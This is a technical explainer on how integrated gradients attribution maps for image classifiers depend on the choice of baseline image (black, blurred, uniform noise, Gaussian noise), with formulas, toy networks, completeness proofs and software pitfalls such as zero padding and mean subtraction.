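# Black, blurred, uniform-noise and Gaussian-noise baselines for integrated gradients on images

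## How integrated gradients uses a baseline image

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. For an image classifier, it scores each pixel's contribution to the output, and the scores form an image called the attribution map. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Sarpong and Commey note in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that it remains the most widely used method that collects gradients along a path.

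IG scores an image by comparing it with a baseline, a second image that the user supplies to represent missing information. Four baselines are common for photographs: an all-black image, a blurred copy of the input, an image of uniform random noise, and a copy of the input with Gaussian noise added. Black is the usual choice. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, use it for the path-based methods they test and call this standard practice. The same network and photograph can yield very different maps under different baselines, and *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of IG, warns that the baseline is "not a benign implementation detail".

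### Pixel scores and the trouble with the gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), the intensities of its pixels, with three numbers per pixel if the image is in colour. It turns the list into one number per class. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) describe these outputs as separate functions, such as one that is high when the image contains a dog and another that is high when it contains a cat. An attribution map concerns one such function, f, usually the one for the highest-scoring class. The value of f may be a probability or a logit, the raw number that the network computes before converting its outputs to probabilities.

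A positive score for xᵢ means that the pixel value raised f, a negative score means that it lowered f, and a score near zero means that it had little influence. The scores describe the network's behavior, which need not match a person's idea of the object. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) presents IG maps for Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. One map highlighted the green background behind a goldfinch, and another left out the black parts of a killer whale. The network may have relied on the background and ignored the black skin, or the baseline may have produced both effects.

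The obvious candidate for a pixel score is the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. Sundararajan and colleagues show why it fails with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) therefore equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 beyond it. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 between them, and the whole increase is due to x because it is the only input. But f is flat at x = 2, so a method that uses only the gradient there gives x a score of 0.

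Image networks behave in much the same way. Sturmfels and colleagues faded a photograph in from its baseline and plotted the network's output for the correct class. The output rose while the photograph was still faint, then hardly changed as the image approached full strength, an effect known as saturation. The gradient measures only the effect of slight changes in pixel values, and such changes rarely alter how a clear photograph is classified.

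### The formula and its two factors

IG replaces the gradient at one point with an average over a path. The path is a straight line through the space of images. At position α, between 0 and 1, lies the image x′ + α(x − x′), which is the baseline x′ at α = 0, the input x at α = 1, and a cross-fade of the two in between. The score of pixel i is

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

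The term in front, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is the difference factor, which measures how far the pixel value lies from its baseline value. The integral is the gradient factor, which is the gradient for that pixel averaged over the images between baseline and input. The difference factor comes from the chain rule. As α runs from 0 to 1, pixel i changes at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so its effect on the output per unit of α is that rate times the gradient.

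In the one-variable example, the difference factor is 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the gradient factor is 1/2 and the score is 1, the full rise of the output. Changing only the baseline changes the score. With a baseline of 1, the whole path lies on the flat part of f, so the gradient factor is 0 and the score is 0. With a baseline of −1, the difference factor is 3, the gradient factor is 2/3 and the score is 2.

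With more than one input, a pixel's score also depends on the baseline values of other pixels. Sarpong and Commey take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each input value scores 1/2. From the baseline (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1. In the second case, x₁ equals its baseline value, so its difference factor is 0 and its score is 0 whatever the gradient. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) trace this guarantee to the form of the equation. The score of x₂ doubled even though its own baseline value stayed at 0 and its difference factor stayed at 1. Its gradient is x₁, which averages 1/2 on the path from (0, 0) and equals 1 throughout the path from (1, 0). Any two pixels of a photograph can interact in the same way, so the difference factor alone does not predict the map.

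### Completeness

The scores of all pixels add up to the change in the output between baseline and input:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x, x′) = f(x) − f(x′)

The IG scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. To prove this, let g(α) be the output at position α on the path. By the chain rule, g′(α) equals the sum over all pixels of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the IG scores on the right.

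ReLU networks have kinks where no gradient exists, so the proof of completeness needs a condition on f. Sundararajan and colleagues required f to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas pointed out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase function meets the condition and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. They instead proved completeness for functions whose steepness has an upper limit and which are differentiable almost everywhere along the integration path, conditions that suit common deep networks.

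Completeness holds for every baseline, so it cannot help anyone choose one. It fixes the sum of the pixel scores but not how that sum is divided among the pixels. The sum also depends on the baseline. Suppose a network gives a photograph a class probability of 0.95. If it gives the black image 0.01, the scores add up to 0.94. If it gives a lightly blurred copy 0.60, they add up to 0.35, and the map accounts only for the drop in probability caused by the blur.

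### Approximating the integral

For a deep network, programs replace the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced images on the path:

IGᵢ(x, x′) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, with k = 1, …, m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the exact integral. They recommend using completeness to check the result, by comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′) and raising m if the two disagree. In the one-variable example, taking the slope at the kink as 0, x gets a score of 0.8 with ten steps and 0.98 with a hundred, compared with an exact score of 1.

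The gap in this check equals the numerical error of the path integral, as *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves. This is the error in the total, and errors of opposite sign in different pixels can cancel, so a small gap does not guarantee that each pixel's score has converged. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) tests convergence more directly by comparing the scores at 1 to 256 steps with those at 300 steps. For AlexNet on ImageNet photographs, 128 steps were enough. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports results for 1,012 images with a black baseline, though it scores routes inside the network rather than pixels. The completeness error was below 1% of the output difference even at the smallest step counts. At 64 steps, the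 highest-ranked routes overlapped by more than 0.9 with those at 512 steps on the vast majority of images.

The default number of steps in software is lower than what many researchers use. Captum, a library for PyTorch models, defaults to 50 steps, according to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation page, and spaces and weights the points unevenly for accuracy. Myana and colleagues use 200 steps, and Sturmfels and colleagues use 500.

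Captum also fills in 0 for every input value if the user supplies no baseline. This gives a black image only if black is 0 on the network's input scale. Many pipelines first subtract an average colour from each photograph, which makes a zero image a flat image of that colour. This difference can affect IG's scores. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues shifted all inputs by a constant without changing the model's predictions, and whether IG's scores stayed the same depended on the baseline.

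### Why a missing pixel needs a value

IG comes from game theory, where the Aumann–Shapley value divides a joint gain among the participants in a large economic system. A game still has a value when a participant stays out, but a pixel can't be left out of an image because convolutional networks slide filters across a complete grid of numbers. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) note in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that nobody can leave a "hole" in the grid for the model to ignore. Some number has to stand in for the absent pixel, and missingness is the assumption about what that number should be.

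Any number used to represent a missing input may already mean something to the model. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A blood sugar of 0 would be fatal, so 0 is a poor way to represent "not measured". With an all-zero baseline, a patient whose reading was 0 would also get a score of 0 for it. Replacement values can also mislead image models. When Jain and colleagues blacked out random 16-by-16 patches until half of each photograph was gone, the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". IG fades the whole image at once instead of cutting square holes, so it may not cause this particular error, but the experiment shows that black pixels can count as evidence for a class.

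IG needs a baseline even for vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process each as a separate token. These models can discard patches, and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends them for attribution studies for that reason. But IG's straight path must start from a value for every pixel, and a discarded patch has no pixel values.

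### What the original paper asks of a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues want the class score at the baseline to be near zero. When f(x′) ≈ 0, the pixel scores add up to roughly f(x), so a reader can interpret them without referring to the baseline. They report that the black image meets this condition for image models.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline that has a near-zero score and also contains no signal, so that whatever appears in the attribution map should belong to the input. A near-zero score is not enough because a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero. If that picture were the baseline, its own features would appear in the map. According to the paper, a black image and an image of noise both lack signal, but black may give cleaner visualizations of edges.

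The near-zero score can be checked by running the network on the baseline. The absence of signal is harder to establish, since the argument for black rests on what people see in a black image. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) gave a model images made only of replacement values, including constant colours and noise, and the model confidently predicted a class for most of them. Such an image can still score near zero for the class being explained, because a network that is confident about "maze" has very little probability left for "goldfinch". With 1,000 classes, almost any image scores near zero for almost any class, so a near-zero score is weak evidence that a baseline contains no signal.

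### The four recipes

Sturmfels and colleagues compared blurred, uniform-noise and Gaussian-noise baselines as alternatives to constant colours such as black. They took the blur from Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, who deleted parts of an image by blurring them. They took the Gaussian noise from SmoothGrad, a method that averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image.

| Baseline | Recipe for x′ | Uses the input? | Random? | Free parameter |
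|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Lowest valid intensity at every pixel | No | No | None |
| Blurred | Input smoothed by a Gaussian kernel of width σ | Yes | No | σ, a distance in pixels |
| Uniform | Independent, even draws from the valid range | No | Yes | None |
| Gaussian | Input plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, kept within the valid range | Yes | Yes | σ, an amount of intensity |

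Each baseline leaves an artifact in the attribution map: black gives dark pixels too little attribution, blur favours edges, and a single draw of either kind of noise adds speckle. The blurred and Gaussian baselines are also made from the input, so with a small σ the object remains visible and the baseline fails both of the original requirements. The two σ's have different units, so a value that erases the object in one baseline may do almost nothing in the other.

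The column on randomness lists the blurred baseline as deterministic, whereas Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) list it as stochastic in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*. They call a baseline method deterministic if two runs on the same input always give the same baseline, and stochastic otherwise. By that definition, a Gaussian blur with a fixed σ is deterministic, because it returns the same image every time. Their label may come from their experiments, which used tables of data instead of images. Table columns have no natural neighbours to blur with, so they computed the blur for 1,000 different column orders and averaged the results.

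## The black baseline and the zero score of dark pixels

A black baseline sets every x′ᵢ to the lowest valid intensity. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the difference factor is then xᵢ, so the score of a pixel value is its intensity times its gradient factor. If xᵢ = 0, the score is 0 whatever the network computes. A low intensity also shrinks the score, so a nearly black value of 0.05 needs a gradient factor twenty times that of a white pixel to reach the same score.

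A colour pixel has three values, so it scores exactly 0 only if red, green and blue are all at their minimum. In a pure red pixel, only the red value can contribute to the score. The green and blue values score 0, even if the network uses the absence of green to distinguish red from yellow.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, so the other pixels share out the whole change in the output among themselves. A network with two pixels shows how this can mislead:

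f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

This is a simple edge detector that responds when the second pixel is brighter than the first. For a black pixel beside a white one, (0, 1), the output is 1. It falls to 0 if either pixel changes to match the other, so it depends on both. From the black baseline (0, 0), the gradients are −1 and 1 along the whole path, and the scores are 0 and 1. From the white baseline (1, 1), the scores are 1 and 0, so in both cases the pixel that differs from the baseline gets all the credit.

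The same argument applies to any constant colour. If every baseline pixel has colour c, the difference factor is xᵢ − cᵢ, so pixels of colour c score 0. For example, white objects score 0 with a white baseline. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) illustrates the problem with black pixels on a car and grey pixels on a house, both of which may matter a great deal to a prediction.

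### A beetle, a whale and a skin lesion

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) includes IG maps for a photograph of a black beetle. The map with a black baseline missed the centre of the beetle and gave high scores to bright pixels in the background. When a white baseline was added, both dark and bright pixels received scores. Both maps used the same network and photograph, so the empty centre in the first is not evidence that the network ignored the beetle's body.

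The killer whale in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* is a similar case. Its black skin would have scored close to 0 even if the network had relied only on the skin. The article also has an interactive figure in which the reader picks a colour from a segmented photograph and IG uses it as the baseline. Pixels of that colour then drop out of the map, including those in the main object. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) reports the same failure for dark objects in its own maps with a zero baseline.

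In some tasks, the network should detect darkness itself. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained a network to sort photographs of skin lesions into melanoma, ordinary moles and benign keratosis. They used noise baselines instead of a black one because black is strongly associated with melanoma, and a black baseline would give the lesion almost no score. They argue this from the formula and show no black-baseline map for comparison. A brown lesion would keep part of its score, but its darkest areas would lose the most.

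A black baseline could also hide a model's mistakes. Margeloiu and colleagues show some maps that highlight hairs and dark regions unrelated to the diagnosis. A black baseline would tend to dim these pixels, so a developer could miss the flaw.

### Maps from networks with random weights

The difference factor can make a map look like the image even when the network has learned nothing. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and found that its IG maps hardly changed. For MNIST handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the original and new maps stayed near 1, the value it takes when both maps rank the pixels in the same order.

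Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of IG, traced this result to the baseline in their reply, *A Note about*. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels score 0 under any network. Shared zeros raise a rank correlation. For example, two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation of more than 0.8 if the same half of the positions in each is set to zero.

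Sundararajan and Taly then left out the black pixels and averaged over 50 images. The correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, but it levelled off at about 0.4 instead of 0. This remaining correlation also comes from the difference factor. With random weights, a map is in effect the image multiplied by random numbers, and two such maps of the same digit correlate at 0.424 on average because both contain the same image.

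These figures are for absolute scores. Adebayo and colleagues had dropped the signs, and when Sundararajan and Taly kept them, the correlation fell to 0 without any other correction. But many published maps, including those of Sturmfels and colleagues, show absolute values, so a clear outline of a bright object in them may come from the photograph alone.

### A black image and an all-zero input

Papers and software often use "zero baseline" and "black baseline" interchangeably. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls zero the canonical choice and describes it as "reasonable, although arbitrary".

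Once a program has subtracted the average colour from an image, a zero baseline, such as Captum's default, is no longer black. It is the average colour, which is a grey for most collections of natural photographs, as Mucsányi and colleagues note. Black pixels then have negative values, so their difference factor is not 0 and they can receive a nonzero score. Pixels of that grey score 0 instead, so the beetle's black body could appear in the attribution map, but a wall of that grey behind it would not.

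In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) rescaled MNIST so that black is −0.42 and white is 2.82. Zero is then a dark grey, 13% of the way from black to white. The black background has a difference factor of −0.42 under a zero baseline, so it can receive a nonzero score, but under a black baseline its score is always zero. Tan therefore treats the zero and black baselines as separate. Tan's black baseline uses the lowest value in the current image, which is true black for a digit but may be a dark grey for a pale photograph.

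Reviews do not always make this distinction. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024) states that IG's default baseline of zeros fails to highlight black objects, but this is true only when zero represents black.

### The input-shift test

Kindermans and colleagues designed a test in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that distinguishes the two baselines. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network that takes the same digits with values from −1 to 0. Adding a constant image m to every input changes the weighted sum in each first-layer neuron by wᵀm, where w is the vector of the neuron's weights. Subtracting wᵀm from the neuron's bias, the constant added to the sum, cancels this change, so the two networks have the same output and gradients for the same digit.

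IG gave identical maps for the two networks with a black baseline, but not with a zero baseline. MNIST digits are white on black, and 0 is white on the second network's input scale. The zero baseline was therefore a black image for the first network and a white image for the second, where the white strokes scored 0.

Tan repeated the test with a shift of 0.5 and got the same result, but considers the comparison unfair because the black baseline moves with the data while the zero baseline stays at zero. The program recomputes the minimum after the shift to set the black baseline. When Tan moved the zero baseline by 0.5 as well, the map matched the original. The formula predicts this, because if the input becomes x + m and the baseline becomes x′ + m, their difference is still x − x′, and the second network has the same gradients along the shifted path as the first had along the original path.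 A map stays the same under a change of scale if the baseline still represents the same picture, which keeping its pixel values fixed does not guarantee.

The black baseline also fails when the shift varies across the image. Kindermans and colleagues added a pattern of checkered boxes to every digit and adjusted the network's biases to cancel it. A baseline with one value for the whole image cannot match this pattern, so the boxes appeared in the difference factor and then in the attribution map.

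Tan added a cross-shaped pattern and reports that giving the zero baseline the same shift did not restore the original map. The argument above implies that it should have, for any m, patterned or not, that the biases cancel exactly, so the biases may not have cancelled the cross exactly. A convolutional layer has one bias per filter for all image positions, so it can cancel a uniform shift but not a cross. Tan used both convolutional and fully connected networks, and only the fully connected ones can cancel the cross exactly.

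The safe procedure is to choose the baseline as a colour and preprocess it the same way as the photograph.

### When the path adds nothing

An older attribution method, input times gradient, uses no path and multiplies each input value by the gradient at the input. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* proves that IG from zero gives exactly the same scores for ReLU networks without bias terms.

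In such a network, multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies every weighted sum by α. ReLU preserves the factor, since ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), and so does max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values. The logit at the end therefore satisfies

f(αx) = α f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives α times the gradient at αx on the left and α times the gradient at x on the right. The two gradients are therefore equal. Every image on the path from zero to x has the same gradient, so the average along the path is just the gradient at the input:

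IGᵢ(x, 0) = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The edge detector ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is a network of this kind. At (0, 1) its gradients are −1 and 1, and multiplying them by the input values gives 0 and 1, the same scores as before.

IG averages gradients along a path to deal with saturation, but the logit of a ReLU network without biases cannot saturate on the path from zero, because it is proportional to α. The saturating example 1 − ReLU(1 − x) depends on its two constants, which act as biases. In an ordinary ReLU network, IG scores from a zero baseline therefore differ from input times gradient only because of biases and other parts that do not scale with the input, such as the conversion of logits to probabilities. Both methods give zero-valued pixels a score of zero.

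If black is encoded as zero, a network without biases gives an all-black image a logit of 0 for every class. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* observes that the output for a zero input is often near zero even with biases. An all-black image is then neutral in the sense that it favours no class, but a black pixel in a photograph can still affect the output. The edge detector gives 0 for two black pixels, yet its response to (0, 1) depends on the first pixel being black.

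### Whether the baseline colour should score zero

Sturmfels and colleagues describe this limitation as inherent in using a baseline. The baseline defines what counts as missing, and a method should not report missing features as important. On this view, a black pixel scores 0 under a black baseline because the user has chosen black to represent missing features.

*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) compares a baseline to the stationary road against which people measure a car's speed. It argues that people likewise describe an image relative to black, so an all-zero image suits most uses. It also allows any other image as the baseline, as long as the user reads the scores as explaining the difference between two outputs in terms of the difference between two inputs.

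Cui and Fan reject the original requirement that the class score at the baseline be near zero. Their example is DETR, a network that finds objects in a photograph and returns a class score and box coordinates for each. Given a black image, DETR still returns boxes and scores. They argue that classifiers usually meet the requirement because the last step, which produces probabilities, pushes most classes towards zero. Box coordinates go through no such step, and working backwards from a desired output to an image that produces it is almost impossible. They conclude that the user should choose the baseline based on the input alone.

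Completeness supports their reading of the scores, since the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′) whether or not f(x′) is small. Their preference for zero is less well supported because they treat a black image and an all-zero input as the same thing. After mean subtraction the two differ, and the argument from human perception supports black while the argument from pixel values supports zero.

Reading the scores as differences from the baseline also leaves some predictions unexplained. Tan mentions a classifier that separates black images from white ones. With a black baseline, a black input is identical to the baseline, so every pixel scores 0 however confident the network is. The map correctly shows that the two images don't differ, but it doesn't explain why the network answered "black".

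The skin lesions pose the same problem in a more practical form. With a black baseline, the scores show what distinguishes the lesion from darkness, while a doctor is more likely to want to know what distinguishes it from healthy skin. A baseline in the colour of the patient's skin would show that, and Cui and Fan's rule allows it. The surrounding skin would then score close to 0, which is what the doctor wants in this case.

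Black pixels can be evidence even in MNIST, where they look like background. An open gap at the top distinguishes many handwritten 4s from 9s. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) averaged IG over many baselines for a network they had trained to produce smooth maps, and they pointed to the top part of the 4 as very important. A black baseline would always give the gap a score of zero.

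### Adding a white baseline

Kapishnikov and colleagues combine a black and a white baseline. They considered several random baselines but found that the maps then change from run to run. Their argument for the pair is that a pixel value x between 0 and 1 lies at distance x from black and 1 − x from white, so the two distances always add up to 1:

|x − 0| + |x − 1| = 1

Every pixel, they conclude, has an equal chance to contribute, and their second beetle map does score dark and bright pixels alike.

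The equation uses absolute values, however, and the difference factor has a sign. It is x for the black baseline and x − 1 for the white one. In a linear model, where the gradient for a pixel is a constant w, the two scores are wx and w(x − 1), and their sum is

wx + w(x − 1) = w(2x − 1)

This is −w for a black pixel, w for a white pixel and 0 for a mid-grey one, so mid-grey has replaced black as the colour that always scores zero. Adding the absolute values of the two scores would give the intended |w| for every pixel, but the signs would be lost and the total would no longer match a change in the output. The signs matter in the XRAI method because it ranks regions by the sum of their scores, with the most positive first.

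In a nonlinear network, the gradient factors on the two paths can differ. A mid-grey pixel then scores half the difference between them, which need not be 0. The edge detector shows both outcomes:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Scores from black | Scores from white | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black beside white (0, 1) | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Mid-grey beside white (0.5, 1) | −0.5 and 1 | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

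Using both black and white baselines suits black objects better than grey ones. It works perfectly for the black pixel, and both sides of the edge receive equal credit. For the mid-grey pixel, the two scores cancel, although the pixel still matters. The output is 0.5, and it would rise to 1 if the pixel turned black and fall to 0 if it turned white.

Another way to avoid zeros is the maximum-distance baseline described by Sturmfels and colleagues. It replaces each pixel value with whichever end of the scale is farther away, so dark values become white and bright values become black. Every difference factor is then at least half the range, and even mid-grey pixels can receive a nonzero score. But the baseline looks like a harsh negative of the photograph, often with the object's outline plainly visible, so it conflicts with the idea that a baseline should contain no information about the image.

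## The blurred baseline and the emphasis on edges

Researchers used blur to remove image content before applying it to IG. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) searched a photograph for the smallest region whose deletion would sharply lower the class score. They compared three ways of deleting a region: painting it an average colour, replacing it with Gaussian noise, and blurring it with a kernel of up to σ = 10 pixels.

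Fong and Vedaldi made blur their default and treated the fully blurred photograph as the image with everything deleted. They wanted deletion to resemble something that happens to real photographs, and blur looks like poor focus. Their other two methods, flat colour and noise, misled the search more easily because they can create sharp colour contrasts. In one example with a flat colour, the search left a pole in place and drew hard-edged shapes in the sky, which still lowered the class score. The search assigns each pixel a mask value m, where 1 means "keep". The printed formula for blur reverses this, since its width σ₀m is greatest at m = 1, so implementations should use 1 − m instead of m.

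Avanti Shrikumar and the other inventors of DeepLIFT, an attribution method that also compares an input with a reference, tried a blurred copy of the whole image as the reference. In the forum thread *Queries on implementing DeepLIFT*, Shrikumar (2018) wrote that the reference should keep the properties the user doesn't care about and scramble the others. A blur keeps broad areas of colour and scrambles fine detail. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the outlines of objects stood out with the blurred reference. Shrikumar found the maps from a black reference more confusing, possibly because they also reflected colour.

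Sturmfels and colleagues introduced the blurred image as a baseline for IG. They wanted a baseline that avoids giving zero attribution to every pixel of one fixed colour, and that reveals less of the photograph than the maximum-distance baseline does. They also warned that it may favour pixels that differ from their neighbours, because IG multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and its blurred value, which is small where neighbouring pixels are similar.

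### Why smooth regions score near zero

Blurring replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of the values around it:

x′ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

The weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1 and shrink with distance along a bell curve of width σ. Because they add up to 1, the difference factor is

xᵢ − x′ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)

The difference factor is the pixel's average contrast with its surroundings. It acts as a high-pass filter, keeping rapid changes across the image and removing slow ones. For stripes that vary as a sine wave and repeat every λ pixels, the blur multiplies the contrast by exp(−2π²σ²/λ²), and the difference factor keeps the rest. With σ = 10, the difference factor keeps 99% of the contrast when the stripes repeat every 20 pixels, 55% when they repeat every 50 and 5% when they repeat every 200.

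Inside a uniform region, every xⱼ equals xᵢ and the difference factor is 0. It is also 0 where brightness changes at a steady rate, as in a sky that fades towards the horizon, because the brighter neighbours on one side cancel the darker ones on the other.

At a straight edge between black and white, again with σ = 10, a white pixel beside the edge has a difference factor of about 0.5. This falls to 0.16 at 10 pixels from the edge, 0.02 at 20 pixels and 0.001 at 30 pixels. The black side has the same values with a minus sign, so a dark beetle on a pale leaf and a pale beetle on a dark leaf have equally strong outlines. A blurred baseline can therefore give the rim of a black beetle a score, which a black baseline cannot. But a pixel 30 pixels inside the rim would need a gradient factor about 370 times as large as a rim pixel's to get the same score, so the centre of a large, uniform beetle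 scores close to zero.

The blurred baseline works especially well for the two-pixel edge detector ReLU(x₂ − x₁). A strong blur turns the input (0, 1) into (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 0. The differences between input and baseline are −0.5 and 0.5, and the gradients are −1 and 1, so each pixel gets an attribution of 0.5. A black or white baseline would give all the attribution to one pixel.

The blurred baseline works badly for a model that relies on colour alone. Suppose the output is the average amount of green in the photograph. Blurring spreads the green around without changing its total, apart from effects at the image border, so f(x) = f(x′) and the scores add up to 0. But every pixel has the same gradient, so the greener side of each edge scores above 0 and the other side below. A map of absolute values would show the outlines of leaves, although the model does not use shape.

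Photographs that are already blurred are another hard case, because a second blur changes them little. In *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024) ran IG with a blurred baseline on out-of-focus and artificially blurred photographs, and the maps did not pick out meaningful features. They conclude that using a blurred baseline assumes smooth features are irrelevant, although the network may use them. They judged the maps by eye, but the same failure follows from the IG formula. A blurred baseline can still do better on numerical tests. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), IG scored higher with a blurred baseline than with a zero one.

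### Too little blur and too much

The blur width σ determines how much of an object's interior can receive a score. The table gives the difference factor for a white disc of radius 50 pixels on an infinite black background. At the disc's centre, this factor equals exp(−50²/2σ²).

| σ in pixels | Centre of the disc | Just inside the rim |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
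| 50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

With a small σ, only pixels near the rim get nonzero scores, and the disc is still plainly visible in the baseline. If the network still recognises the object in the blurred copy, the scores sum to very little. For the edge detector, a weak blur might turn (0, 1) into (0.2, 0.8). The output at this baseline is already 0.6, so the two pixels score 0.2 each and the map accounts for only the remaining 0.4. Plotting software usually rescales each map to its own brightest pixels, so a map that accounts for 4% of the output can look as strong as one that accounts for 90%.

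The amount of blur needed depends on the network. Developers often make networks more robust by training them on altered photographs, including blurred ones. Choi and colleagues point out that such a network may be as confident about a blurred baseline as about the original, or even more confident, in which case the attribution scores add up to zero or less. Blurring part of an image can also raise a class score. When Fong and Vedaldi perturbed a box around a truck's rear bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. It therefore makes sense to report f(x′) along with σ.

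A large σ brings back the problem of constant colours. As σ grows without limit, the blurred image approaches the photograph's average colour everywhere, as Wang and colleagues note, and pixels of that colour score 0. The colour that scores 0 now differs between photographs and is close to the colour of whatever fills most of the frame. If a black object covers 80% of a photograph and the rest is white, the average is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The object's pixels have a difference factor of −0.2 and the background's have 0.8, so the background's factor is four times as large in magnitude before the network's gradients are taken into account.

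No value of σ avoids both problems for every photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues used σ = 20 in their numerical tests and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. The effect of a given σ also depends on resolution, because σ is measured in pixels. If a photograph is enlarged to twice its width and height, σ = 20 blurs its content only as much as σ = 10 did before.

### Blur at the image border

Near the border, the kernel reaches past the edge of the photograph, so the software has to supply pixel values there. Common blur functions do this in different ways. ImageJ's *GaussianBlur.java* repeats the nearest edge pixel. The medical-scan library dicaugment uses zeros by default, and a blur function in imgaug, a library for altering training images, mirrors the photograph at its border.

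Padding the image with zeros before blurring can create an edge where the photograph has none. In an all-white image, where black is 0 and white is 1, half of the kernel's weight at a border pixel falls on the black padding, so the blurred value and the difference factor are both 0.5. At a corner, three quarters of the weight falls on the padding and the difference factor is 0.75. With σ = 20 and an image of 299 by 299 pixels, a quarter of all pixels lie within 20 pixels of the border, where the difference factor is at least 0.16. A pale sky could then acquire a bright frame in the attribution map. Mirroring the image or repeating its edge pixels leaves a uniform image uniform, so neither method produces this frame.

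Border handling also determines what the image converges to as the blur widens, because almost all of a very wide kernel's weight falls outside the photograph. Mirroring gives a limit close to the photograph's average colour, padding with zeros gives the black baseline, and repeating the edge pixels gives the average of the four corner pixels. Two programs given the same photograph and the same large σ can therefore produce quite different baselines.

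### Blur Integrated Gradients

IG with a blurred baseline still follows a straight line. Halfway along it, the image is an equal mix of the blurred copy and the sharp photograph, so coarse shapes and fine texture return at the same time. In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) proposed a different path, called Blur Integrated Gradients (Blur IG). It passes through successively less blurred versions of the photograph, so coarse shapes appear first and fine texture last.

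Blur IG is easy to confuse with ordinary IG that uses a blurred baseline. The Google Cloud documentation describes a blur setting as motivated by Blur IG, but the setting builds a linear path from the blurred image to the input, which is ordinary IG. If the user does not set the blur width, the baseline is black.

Let L(α) be the photograph blurred with the kernel exp(−r²/α)/(πα), where r is the distance from the pixel. Here α measures the amount of blur, and the kernel's width is σ = √(α/2). The Blur IG score of pixel i is

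BlurIGᵢ(x) = ∫ ∂f(L(α))/∂Lᵢ × ∂Lᵢ/∂α dα, taken from α = ∞ down to α = 0

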